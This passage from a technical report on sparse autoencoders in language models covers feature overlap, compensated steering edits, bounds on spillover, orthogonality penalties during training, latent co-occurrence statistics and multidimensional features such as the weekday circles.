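Larger edits to one feature are more likely to change the values of others noticeably. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a latent outside its observed range to get interesting results, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. If a latent's maximum were 5, for example, clamping it from zero to ten times that maximum would change it by 50, and an overlap of 0.02 with another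 feature would shift that feature's readout by 1. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such large values because related features normally occur together, while a clamp changes only one of them.

### Cancelling the shifts in other active features

A researcher can keep the readouts of the other active features constant by adding suitable amounts of their directions to the edit. Let A be the set of k active features, and let G_A be its k-by-k Gram matrix. An edit that adds xⱼ units of each active direction changes the active readouts by G_A x. To move readout i by Δ and leave the other active readouts alone, x has to satisfy

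G_A x = Δuᵢ, so x = Δ G_A⁻¹uᵢ

where uᵢ is the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. This compensated edit is the shortest one that works. Any other vector with the same effect on the active readouts differs from it by something perpendicular to all the active directions, which only adds length.

Take two active features whose directions overlap by 0.6, and suppose the researcher wants to raise the first readout by 1 without moving the second. The equations are

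x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 1
0.6x₁ + x₂ = 0

and the solution is x₁ = 1.5625 and x₂ = −0.9375. The researcher therefore adds more than one unit of the first direction and subtracts almost one unit of the second. The plain edit, which adds one unit of the first direction, has length 1, and the compensated edit has length 1.25. In general, for two directions with overlap ρ, the length is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times the change in the readout. It is 2.3 times at an overlap of 0.9 and about 7 times at 0.99.

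When activations are sparse, compensation can add very little to the length of the edit. If the directions are random, holding 19 other readouts fixed in 2,304 dimensions lengthens the edit by only about 0.4%. Holding 2,303 others fixed, the most that linear independence allows, typically makes it about 48 times as long. Compensation also requires a much longer edit when a few active directions nearly coincide, even if there are only two.

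With this construction, a researcher can set each active readout to any nearby value without changing the others if two conditions hold. The active features' directions must be linearly independent, because otherwise G_A has no inverse, and the edit must be small enough that the inactive features stay below their thresholds. The same calculation works for latent activations if the encoder directions replace the readout directions.

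The pentagon from earlier shows how wide the range of "nearby" values can be. Here, a feature counts as on when its readout exceeds 0.1. Neighbouring features 2 and 3 both start at 1, and the researcher varies feature 2 while holding feature 3 fixed. Because r₁ = 0.618r₂ − r₃, feature 1 switches on when r₂ rises above 1.78. Because r₄ = 0.618r₃ − r₂, feature 4 switches on when r₂ falls below 0.52. Between these values, feature 2 can vary without changing feature 3 or switching on any other feature.

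Woodward's condition is stronger than the local version because it covers every value of every variable, including variables that are currently off. The local version also applies to a different set of features for each activation.

### When "set feature i to c" is ambiguous

Both edits in the two-feature example raise the readout of feature 1 by 1, but they may have opposite effects on later layers. Suppose some output equals r₁ − 2r₂ (the coefficients are invented). The compensated edit raises this output by 1. The plain edit also raises r₂ by 0.6, so the output changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If a researcher reports only that they raised feature 1 by 1, readers can't predict even the direction of the effect.

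Spirtes and Scheines pointed out that the same total cholesterol can come from different mixtures of LDL and HDL, so setting the total to a given level does not determine what happens to the heart. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses this case to explain when an intervention is well-defined. The effect of interest must be determinate enough under some conceivable ideal intervention, and the researcher must be able to identify it reasonably unambiguously from the intervention actually available. In Dong's imagined trial, diets keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. The result has no clear causal interpretation, because other diets could have produced the same two totals through different mixtures of LDL and HDL.

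Dong adds that whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. Setting total cholesterol may be ambiguous for heart disease but well-defined for some other outcome. Likewise, if an output depends only on r₁, the plain and compensated edits have the same effect on it, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for that output.

The plain edit shifts r₂ along with r₁ because both readouts are functions of the same activation, not because r₁ affects r₂. The edit therefore does not measure the total effect of feature 1, which would include changes in feature 2 only if feature 1 caused them. If both readouts are variables in the graph, the plain edit changes the output by a route that bypasses feature 1, which Woodward's definition of an intervention forbids.

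The compensated edit is not the only edit that avoids this fault. With 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the researcher can add any vector from a 2,284-dimensional space without changing any of the 20 readouts, though later layers may respond to the addition. Choosing the shortest edit is a sensible convention, but the instruction does not require it. The compensated edit also varies between inputs because it depends on which other features are active.

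Compensation is not always cleaner than the plain edit. Suppose the later layers read "cat" and "happy" with the probes that Garg and colleagues describe, each perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The plain edit along the "cat" vector then changes "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" alone. At an overlap of 0.6, the compensated edit changes the "cat" probe by about 1.56 and the "happy" probe by −0.94. The compensated edit is clean when the network instead reads each feature along its own direction, so researchers need to know how the rest of the network reads a feature to tell which edit isolates it. They should at least report the vector they added, along with the feature and its new value.

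### The least possible spillover

When there are more features than dimensions, a plain edit always disturbs some readouts. An averaged form of the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the total disturbance.

Let all d directions have length one. The Gram matrix then has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same number as the squares of the eigenvalues. That number is smallest when the m nonzero eigenvalues all equal d/m, which gives a total of d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of features shows that, on average over features, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least

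d/m − 1

An edit of size Δ therefore causes a total squared spillover of at least (d/m − 1)Δ², averaged over the features a researcher might edit. For d = 65,536 directions in the m = 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this lower bound is about 27.4Δ². Its square root is about 5.2Δ, so the changes in the other readouts, taken together, are more than five times as large as the intended change.

Editing one feature shifts the others only slightly when the spillover is spread evenly over all 65,535 of them. The root-mean-square overlap is about 0.02, so an edit of size 1 moves a typical readout by about 0.02, which most thresholds would hide. If 19 other features are active, the root of the summed squares of their shifts is about 0.09. Random directions come close to the ideal of an even spread, with squared overlaps that total about 28.4 instead of 27.4.

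Better encoder directions cannot lower the limit. If each direction is scaled so that an edit of size 1 moves its own latent by 1 before the threshold, the matrix of shifts still has ones on its diagonal and rank at most m, so the same minimum applies. Compensated edits do not lower it either, because they leave the active readouts unchanged but still spill over onto the inactive ones.

### Spillover in trained dictionaries

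Overlap between features is very uneven in trained dictionaries. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and measured the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. The average was 0.354 at layer 20 for BatchTopK, a common type of SAE that keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs. Clamping a latent up by 1 would typically raise the readout of its nearest neighbour by about a third, which is about 17 times the root-mean-square change for an evenly spread dictionary.

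Close neighbours often have related meanings, which makes the spillover harder to notice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares latents that have many close neighbours with latents that have few. Adding the decoder direction of a latent with many close neighbours also moves the activation along the neighbours' directions. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, such as refusing a request, a smaller edit is enough to produce it. The edit then seems especially effective, but part of its effect may come from the neighbours.

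In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured how far edits spread through later layers. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each test added one unit of a latent's decoder direction at the last token of a text and applied another SAE at a later layer. The main measure was how many of that second SAE's frequently active latents changed by more than 0.05.

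For small edits, the change in a later latent j is approximately

Δ ∇φⱼ(h)·wᵢ

where φⱼ is the function that computes latent j from the edited activation, and its gradient ∇φⱼ(h) gives the direction in which φⱼ increases fastest. If j belongs to an SAE at the edited layer and is on, the gradient is simply eⱼ, and the formula gives the shift from re-encoding. At a later layer, the gradient also reflects everything the network computes in between, so overlap at the edited layer is only part of the story.

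Duan predicted the count from geometric properties of the latents alone and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 and 0.54 in Llama, but 0.33 in Gemma and only 0.09 in Pythia. In GPT-2, the strongest single predictor was how closely a decoder direction aligns with its nearest neighbours. In Pythia and Llama, it was how strongly the direction directly affects the model's output scores.

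Duan also tested whether such predictions help a researcher choose latents. In GPT-2, latents predicted from the geometry to be clean changed 3.5 later latents per unit of effect on the output, compared with 4.0 for those predicted to be messy. The improvement is modest, and the evidence for it weakened under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The count also includes changes that the geometry does not cause. If a feature for French text switches on later features for French grammar, those changes count as side effects, although they may be part of what the feature normally does in the network.

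### Training dictionaries to overlap less

Some of the overlap comes from how SAEs learn, not from the network they are trained on. Korznikov and colleagues discuss feature absorption, in which a latent for words that start with E fails to fire on "elephant" because a more specific latent for "elephant" fires instead. The decoder direction for "elephant" then contains some of the direction for "starts with E", so adding the "elephant" direction also adds some of the "starts with E" direction.

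To reduce overlap between latents, OrtSAE adds a penalty to the training objective. At each step, it divides the 65,536 latents at random into eight groups. Within each group, it finds every latent's largest cosine with another latent, squares it, and averages the results. Grouping avoids comparing all pairs at once, and because the groups are redrawn at each step, a close pair that escapes the penalty at one step will probably be penalized at a later one.

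The table gives the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 70 latents active per input. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones learn broad features and the larger ones add detail.

| Type of SAE | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.784 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
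| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 |

OrtSAE has less than a third as much overlap as BatchTopK and reconstructs inputs almost as well. The Matryoshka SAE has slightly more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption, so less overlap does not always mean less absorption.

Less overlap made edits more precise in some tests but not in others. Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether a researcher can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK at removing misleading associations, such as using gender to guess a person's profession.

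*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the inner product between the encoder direction of one broad feature and the decoder direction of another. This product, eⱼ·wᵢ, determines how far an edit moves another latent before the threshold is applied, so it is a more direct target than the overlap between decoder directions. The paper's stated aims are to avoid redundant features and make features easier to combine.

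*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an encoder that chooses one direction, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and looks for the next direction in what remains. Features at different levels of a hierarchy can then be nearly perpendicular, but features at the same level can overlap, because the method does not try to make the whole dictionary orthogonal. Each choice depends on the previous ones, so an edit that changes an early choice can also change which latents the encoder picks afterwards.

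No penalty can push the average total of squared overlaps below d/m − 1. A penalty can spread the overlap more evenly, so that each shift is small enough for thresholds to hide, or it can reduce the number of directions in use.

### A bound on the effect of interference

A theorem by Miller and colleagues relates overlap to a network's output. In the ideal case, which defines the correct output, a matrix A turns the feature coefficients f directly into scores Af, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The network stores the features as h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ and reads each one along its own direction, so its readouts are Gf and its scores are AGf.

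Now add Δ to one coefficient. The ideal scores and the network's scores differ by A(G − I)(f + Δuᵢ), where I is the identity matrix, so the gap disappears if all directions are perpendicular. Softmax changes probabilities by at most half as much as the scores change, measured as distances. Let S be the average, over features, of a direction's total squared overlap with all the others. Averaged over the choice of feature i, the expected squared distance between the two lists of probabilities is then at most

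½‖A‖² ( E‖(G − I)f‖² + Δ²S )

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and E stands for the average over inputs. The first term comes from interference that was present before the edit, and the second from the spillover of the edit itself. If k randomly chosen features are active, with independent coefficients of mean zero and variance σ², the bound becomes

½‖A‖² S (kσ² + Δ²)

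so lower overlap reduces both terms.

The bound is loose for a dictionary of realistic size. By the Welch bound, S is at least 27.4 for the Gemma dictionary. With 20 active features and ‖A‖, σ and Δ all equal to 1, the formula allows a squared distance of up to 288, but the squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2. An upper bound can also show only that low overlap limits the damage, not that high overlap causes it. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues did find that dictionaries with less overlap produced smaller errors, as expected.

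The theorem applies to a network that reads features linearly along their own directions, so it doesn't cover thresholds or separate probes, both of which can remove interference. It also assumes that the coefficients are independent and that an experimenter can change them one at a time. Its result concerns how far the network's output falls short of the ideal.

### Swapping names in Gemma

To test the idea in a language model, Miller and colleagues took an SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on mathematical word problems. At each step, they penalised the squared inner products between a random sample of 1,024 decoder directions. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 so that all information had to pass through it, and adapted the language model to work with it. They made four versions this way, one with no penalty and three with penalties of 10⁻⁶,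 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between them.

For the edits, they found 12 latents that stand for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about a man. Wherever the latent for the original name was active, they switched it off and added another name's direction with a coefficient of 200. Replacing each of the 12 names with each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. An ideal edit would change the name in the model's written solution and leave the rest unchanged.

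The old name almost always disappeared. Without a penalty, the new name appeared in about 62.2% of solutions. This share rose with each increase in the penalty, reaching 74.9% with the strongest. The share of correct answers stayed between about 60% and 66% across all the penalties and coefficients tested, with no significant differences between penalties.

Their measures of unintended change were less consistent. One measures how much wording the solutions before and after the edit share. It was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 at the two middle penalties, and 0.773 at the strongest. The other measures how much the set of latents used during the solution changed, so lower scores are better. It was 0.222 without a penalty, 0.254 and 0.235 at the middle penalties, and 0.214 at the strongest. By both measures, a moderate penalty was worse than none, and the strongest was only slightly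 better than none. If less overlap always meant less interference in the output, both scores should have improved with each increase in the penalty.

Results for other concepts were also mixed. With animals, the correct new word appeared in 93.4% of solutions under the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one, a difference Miller and colleagues treat as negligible. The share of correct answers was 72.5% under the strongest penalty and 62.8% without one. Places were harder to judge because the solutions often did not need to mention them. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, new names again appeared more often as the penalty increased. Old names sometimes remained, but the two strongest penalties removed them more reliably.

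With the strongest penalty, the Gemma SAE also used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did without a penalty. Fewer directions in the same space can overlap less, so part of the improvement may come from representing fewer features. The language model had also adapted to the frozen dictionary, so the results may not carry over to an SAE attached to an unmodified model.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the task is limited because the name of the person in a word problem does not affect the answer. The answer is 624 pages a year whether the problem is about Mike or Jason. The unchanged accuracy therefore suggests that swapping names did not disrupt the arithmetic much, but it does not show that a researcher could change one quantity, such as the number of pages in a letter, and have the model use the new value while every other quantity stayed the same.

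## Which combinations of features inputs produce

So far, this report has counted a combination of feature values as realizable if some activation has it. An experimenter can produce any activation by overwriting a layer, but a network running normally produces only those that some input causes. Many combinations never appear in the text that researchers examine. The implications for independent settability depend on why these combinations are missing.

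### Why two features may never appear together

The meanings of some properties rule out certain combinations. A single token can't name both Monday and Tuesday. A word can't be "elephant" without starting with E, though other words start with E too. Exclusions like these count against independent fixability, because Woodward requires combinations to be consistent with the semantic relations among the variables. "Names Monday" and "names Tuesday", treated as two yes/no variables of one token, fail independent fixability for much the same reason as total cholesterol and its parts.

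A single day can't be both Monday and Tuesday, but a network's readouts for both can be high at once if the two directions allow it. The network might represent both days as possible referents of a phrase, or the text might have mentioned both days earlier. Researchers therefore need to say whether their variable is the property or the number that represents it.

Other combinations make sense but are unreachable, meaning that no input produces them. Suppose two units receive the same number x, and unit A outputs ReLU(x) while unit B outputs ReLU(x − 1). B is never on while A is off, because any x above 1 is also above 0. An experimenter can still overwrite A with 0 and B with 1 and run the later layers on the result. Only the way the network computes A and B rules this combination out, and that does not violate Woodward's condition. The condition likewise allows combinations of positions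 and momenta that the dynamics exclude.

In this example, one line of arithmetic proves that the combination is unreachable. In a language model, a proof would have to cover every possible text. Counting the possible texts can rule out combinations only when the texts are very short. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which gives roughly 2^252 texts of 14 tokens. There are roughly 2^259 possible sets of 20 latents, so some of these sets can't occur at the end of a text that short. With 15 tokens there are about 2^269 texts, which is more than the number of sets, so counting no longer rules any out.

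Finally, a combination may be only rare, like a recipe in Basque that mentions submarine cables. The features can still be set at the same time.

### What a sample can show

Rare pairs of features are very hard to tell from impossible ones by looking at text. If two latents fire independently, each on one token in 10,000, they fire together on average on one token in 100 million. A researcher who scans 35 million tokens should expect 0.35 joint firings and has about a 70% chance of finding none.

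A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs. If every latent fired independently on one token in 10,000, about 37% of the pairs, or 790 million, would still never fire together in a scan of 100 million tokens. A long list of such pairs is therefore expected even if nothing prevents them from firing together.

A single joint firing shows that a pair can occur, but finding none in N tokens shows only that the rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Establishing that the two latents above fire together less often than chance would take around 300 million tokens, and more in practice because neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other. Even a pair that occurs less often than chance may still be reachable.

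This method doesn't work for larger combinations. Three such latents would fire together once in a trillion tokens, and there are about 47 trillion triples. Data on pairs can't replace data on larger sets, as the example of the two coins and their match showed. Each token also shows only one pattern of active latents, so a trillion tokens can show at most about 2^40 of the 2^259 patterns with 20 active latents.

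### Measured co-occurrence

Researchers often measure how strongly two latents go together with the phi coefficient. Let n be the number of tokens, Nᵢ and Nⱼ the numbers on which latents i and j fire, and N₁₁ the number on which both fire. Then

φ = (n·N₁₁ − NᵢNⱼ) / √(Nᵢ(n − Nᵢ)Nⱼ(n − Nⱼ))

This is the ordinary correlation between two variables that are each 0 or 1. It is 0 if the latents fire together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always fire together.

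Phi barely distinguishes mutual exclusion from independence when latents are rare. If two latents each fire at rate p and never together, φ equals −p/(1 − p). This is −0.67 for two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens, but about −0.0001 for two that each fire on one token in 10,000, which is close to the value of zero expected under independence. A value near zero therefore rules out strict exclusion between frequent latents but is very weak evidence against it for rare ones.

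In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) computed φ for an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, using 35 million tokens of web text. About 64 latents were active per token. Whether a latent fires in a BatchTopK SAE like this one depends partly on what else is in the batch, so Levinson gave each latent its own fixed threshold before counting.

The mean absolute value of φ was 0.00227 over roughly 209 million pairs. About 75.7% of pairs had a negative φ, and the median was about −0.0005. A few pairs were much more strongly associated, with φ up to about 0.13. If two latents fire equally often, a φ of 0.13 means that each fires on about 13% of the tokens where the other fires. At the average firing rate of one token in 320, that is more than 40 times the rate expected by chance.

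Levinson attributes the many negative values to sparsity, since only a few latents can be on at once. Sparsity seems to explain only a small part of the effect. If exactly 64 latents with equal rates fired on every token, the average φ would be −1/20,479, or about −0.00005, a tenth of the measured median. Most of the rest may come from latents that fire on different kinds of text. The median is still much closer to zero than the −0.003 that two latents with average rates would have if they never fired together.

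Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members fired together more often than chance. In SAEs with more latents, co-occurrence was less common and the clusters were smaller. Most latents in a cluster had a meaning of their own, but some made sense only in combination with the others.

The dictionary affects these numbers. Levinson trained a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the first one's decoder directions from 1,800 directions of its own, and penalised the first SAE whenever the second could do this easily. The penalty lowered the average size of φ by 7.5% and increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. A penalty more than three times as strong raised φ instead. Levinson suggests that a strong penalty pushes directions apart even when their shared geometry reflects real structure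 in the data.

With the moderate penalty, one latent for the word "too" became two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". A single "too" normally has only one of these senses, so the new dictionary has two latents that exclude each other by meaning, where the old one had a single latent. Levinson also scanned SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 9B, but used only 5 million tokens and describes that scan as underpowered.

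### How co-occurrence shapes the directions

Which features occur together in training also influences the directions a network gives them. In one experiment with their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions to represent four features, grouped in two pairs. When the features in a pair were always present or absent together, though their strengths varied separately, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions. When the features in a pair never occurred together, it tended to give them opposite directions.

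If two features never occur together, a model can store both in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, w₂ = −w₁. When feature 1 is present with strength 1, the readouts are 1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1 and 0. This fails only when both features are present. Equal strengths, for example, cancel to the zero vector. If the training data never contain both features at once, this failure doesn't add to the training loss.

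When two features have opposite directions, every activation satisfies r₁ + r₂ = 0, so an experimenter cannot make both readouts positive. A combination that was only rare or absent in the training data is then impossible to set, at least in terms of readouts. Two properties whose meanings don't conflict can therefore fail Woodward's condition because of the data on which the network learned them.

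If the directions are only nearly opposite, the combination is possible but requires an unusually long activation vector.

Features that usually occur together can be the easiest to set separately, if the network has enough room for them. In a larger toy network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between the sets. But when Elhage and colleagues put three correlated pairs into two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair side by side. It kept all six features apart if each was present on less than about 5% of inputs. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another until each had only a single direction, the sum of its two members, so changing one member also changed the other.

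Language models also have latents with opposite directions, but the explanation may be different. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. These tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, and each pair reconstructs one direction in the network's activations. Since latent activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that goes both up and down. The two latents are better understood as halves of one variable than as two features that happen to exclude each other. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions dense latents occupy and trained new SAEs, far fewer of them appeared, which suggests that dense latents reflect something in the network and not just a quirk of SAE training.

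### Overlap between features that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them. In such cases interference is useful, whereas so far it has appeared mainly as an error that a network has to tolerate or filter out.

Suppose two features always have the same value f in training, and the network represents both in one dimension, with each feature's direction equal to 1/√2. The activation is then √2·f, and each readout is f, which is correct. Half of each readout comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature. If an experimenter builds an activation with the first feature at 1 and the second at 0, both readouts are ½. They are wrong because the interference gives the correct readout only when the two features have the same value.

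Prieto and colleagues studied the effect with word data. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded, with a 1 or a 0, whether each word appeared in them. They trained small networks on about 1.6 million of these inputs to compress the list of words and reconstruct it. The reconstruction of word i is

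f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other words and bᵢ is an offset. The first term comes from the word itself and the sum is the interference. Because the researchers chose the features themselves, they could compare the geometry directly with how often the words occur together.

The names of the months co-occurred in a cyclic pattern in the text, with January appearing more often with December and February than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto the two dimensions in which they varied most. The directions for seasonal words pointed towards those of their months, so "December" added to the reconstruction of "Christmas" when both were present. When all twelve months appeared together, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled, which helped avoid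 a false positive.

A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months (R² = 0.98), even though no two months had perpendicular directions. A plane allows only two independent readouts, so twelve words that vary with some freedom couldn't be recovered this accurately if they differed only within the plane where they form a circle. The months presumably also differ along other dimensions that the projection onto this plane hides. If so, an experimenter could set them separately by adding suitable vectors.

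Reconstruction of words associated with the Beatles depended much more on context. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real text, with an R² above 0.5, but almost not at all when one of these words appeared alone. In 81% of the test inputs that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Setting the coefficient for "Beatles" to 1 and all others to 0 therefore produces an activation from which this network can hardly recover the word. The offset and the ReLU prevent the usual context alone from switching "Beatles" on.

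Whether a network uses overlap like this depends on how many dimensions it has and how it is trained. In a simpler test with twelve features that were correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it made all the directions perpendicular. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours using correlations. To filter interference with ReLU, the network needs directions of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the data mostly vary in m dimensions, the network can exploit the correlations with squared weights that add up to only about m.

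These networks are much simpler than language models, and Prieto and colleagues do not claim to fully explain when each mechanism dominates. Still, the networks reproduce the clusters of related features that researchers find in real models. The older view that interference is pure noise does not explain these clusters well.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) argues that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine, and disputes that overlap is a by-product of compression at all. For example, "surprise" should lead to joy when combined with "birthday" and to anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin distinguishes this from co-occurrence, since two features can appear together often without the network computing anything from the combination.

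To test the idea, Claflin added a component to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. The component used weighted sums of latents and products of pairs of latents to reconstruct what the SAE missed. Training the two together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with the SAE alone. In an earlier version trained in stages, the weighted sums made up 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%, so the evidence that combinations are important is weak.

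Claflin also clamped one latent derived from this component and reported that its effect on word scores depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because the latent was the most responsive of 7,500, and the interaction was about as significant when Claflin clamped it to zero. The directions in the jointly trained SAE overlapped about as much as those in the ordinary one. If overlap existed to encode how concepts combine, one might expect less of it once a separate component encoded this.

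Prieto and colleagues have better evidence that overlap can be useful, because they could trace it to known correlations. Under either account, there are still limits on how many values can be set at once, but it is less obvious that an edit should cancel every shift in related features, since the network may be using some of that overlap.

### Features that need more than one dimension

When the values of several directions depend strongly on one another, it may be better to treat the directions as a single feature with several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define when this is so in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They take a feature to be a function that assigns a point with one or more coordinates to each input in some set, and call the feature active on that set.

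A feature with several dimensions is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts a and b in at least one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

A feature can be split into two parts, a and b, if their values are independent across inputs, as latitude and longitude could be. It can also be split if the distribution of its values is a mixture, in which some of the inputs vary only in a while b stays constant, and these do not overlap with the rest. A set of features with one for each breed of dog is an example of a mixture. A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible.

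Points spread around a circle are irreducible. If x = cos θ and y = sin θ, then x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. Rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, because the rotated points still form the same circle.

Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that a single projection can place close to zero. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, the separability index was 0.95 bits, where independent parts would score 0, and the mixture index was 0.475.

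They found such features by grouping SAE decoder directions that point in similar ways and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. The sparsity penalty encourages SAEs to form these groups. Describing a point in a plane with two perpendicular directions usually takes two active latents, so the penalty favors learning many directions and using one at a time. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in GPT-2 small, and Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. All three GPT-2 groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 by a combination of the two scores.

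The circles affect how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions about days and months. The models correctly answered 125 and 143, respectively, of 144 questions such as which month comes four months after January. Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle for one day or month with the point for another. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

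Whether features are irreducible does not determine whether their values can be set independently. The two coordinates of a circle depend heavily on each other, but if they belong to perpendicular directions, an experimenter can set both to any values, including the centre of the circle, which no weekday occupies. The definition of irreducibility also treats features that never occur together as separate, even if their meanings exclude each other and they therefore fail Woodward's condition. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and not based on interventions. A later section discusses one response, which is to merge the dependent features into a single variable.

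The weekday circle also shows that the right inputs can fill a gap in the data. The names of the seven days occupy seven separate places, with nothing between them. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations moved towards Tuesday, and with phrases such as "very early on Monday" they moved towards Sunday. Inputs can therefore produce values between the days, which a scan of the bare names would have missed.

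A circle can also arise without any correlations between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say where one American city lies relative to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. Linear probes could read the cities' coordinates from its activations with an R² of 0.98, even for cities not used to fit the probes, so the cities formed a map. The paper calls features like these coordinates value-coding, in contrast to presence-coding features such as whether a word occurs. "Seattle" and "Denver" are different values of the same pair of variables, so the network can't meaningfully be set fully to both at once, just as a place can't have two longitudes. In the paper's word data, by contrast, all twelve months can be present together, and the circle came from how often they occurred together.

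### When co-occurrence hides features from an SAE

Any measurement of latents assumes that the SAE found the right features, and co-occurrence also affects whether it does. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with four artificial features that have perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE showed feature absorption, as with "elephant" and "starts with E".

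With absorption, the common feature's latent stays off when the rare feature's latent fires. The two latents then appear mutually exclusive, although the rare feature never occurs in the data without the common one. Some of the negative associations measured between latents could therefore come from the SAE rather than from the network.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a result about how much co-occurrence is compatible with recovering features. For two features i and j, consider the share of inputs containing i that also contain j, and let ρ be the largest such share over all pairs. Their condition is that ρ be much smaller than

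1/√d

where d is the number of features. They also assume that only a few features are present at a time, that their coefficients are not negative and usually not tiny, and that their directions overlap little. Under these conditions, the data determine the feature directions approximately, apart from their lengths and the possibility of splitting one feature into several.

If we connect every two inputs that share a feature, all the inputs containing a particular feature form a cluster. When features seldom occur together, few connections link different clusters, so the clusters are easy to tell apart. They become harder to tell apart as features occur together more often.

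A second theorem shows that a simplified version of the paper's training method finds every feature with high probability if the directions are random, all features are about equally common and the SAE has enough latents. Both theorems give sufficient conditions for recovery, so neither proves that recovery fails above the threshold. The evidence for that comes from a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the threshold is 1/16. The share of recovered features dropped sharply as ρ approached this value, and at the threshold the latents were no longer clearly aligned with the true features.

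The condition is very strict for large dictionaries. With 65,536 features, the threshold is 1/256, so no feature may be active on even 0.4% of the inputs where another is active. "December" surely accompanies "Christmas" more often than that. When one feature implies another, as "elephant" implies "starts with E", ρ is 1. In Levinson's dictionary of 20,480 latents, the threshold would be about 0.7%, but the most strongly associated latents fired together about 13% of the time. This comparison suggests that the theorem does not cover ordinary language, although latents are not the same as the network's own features.

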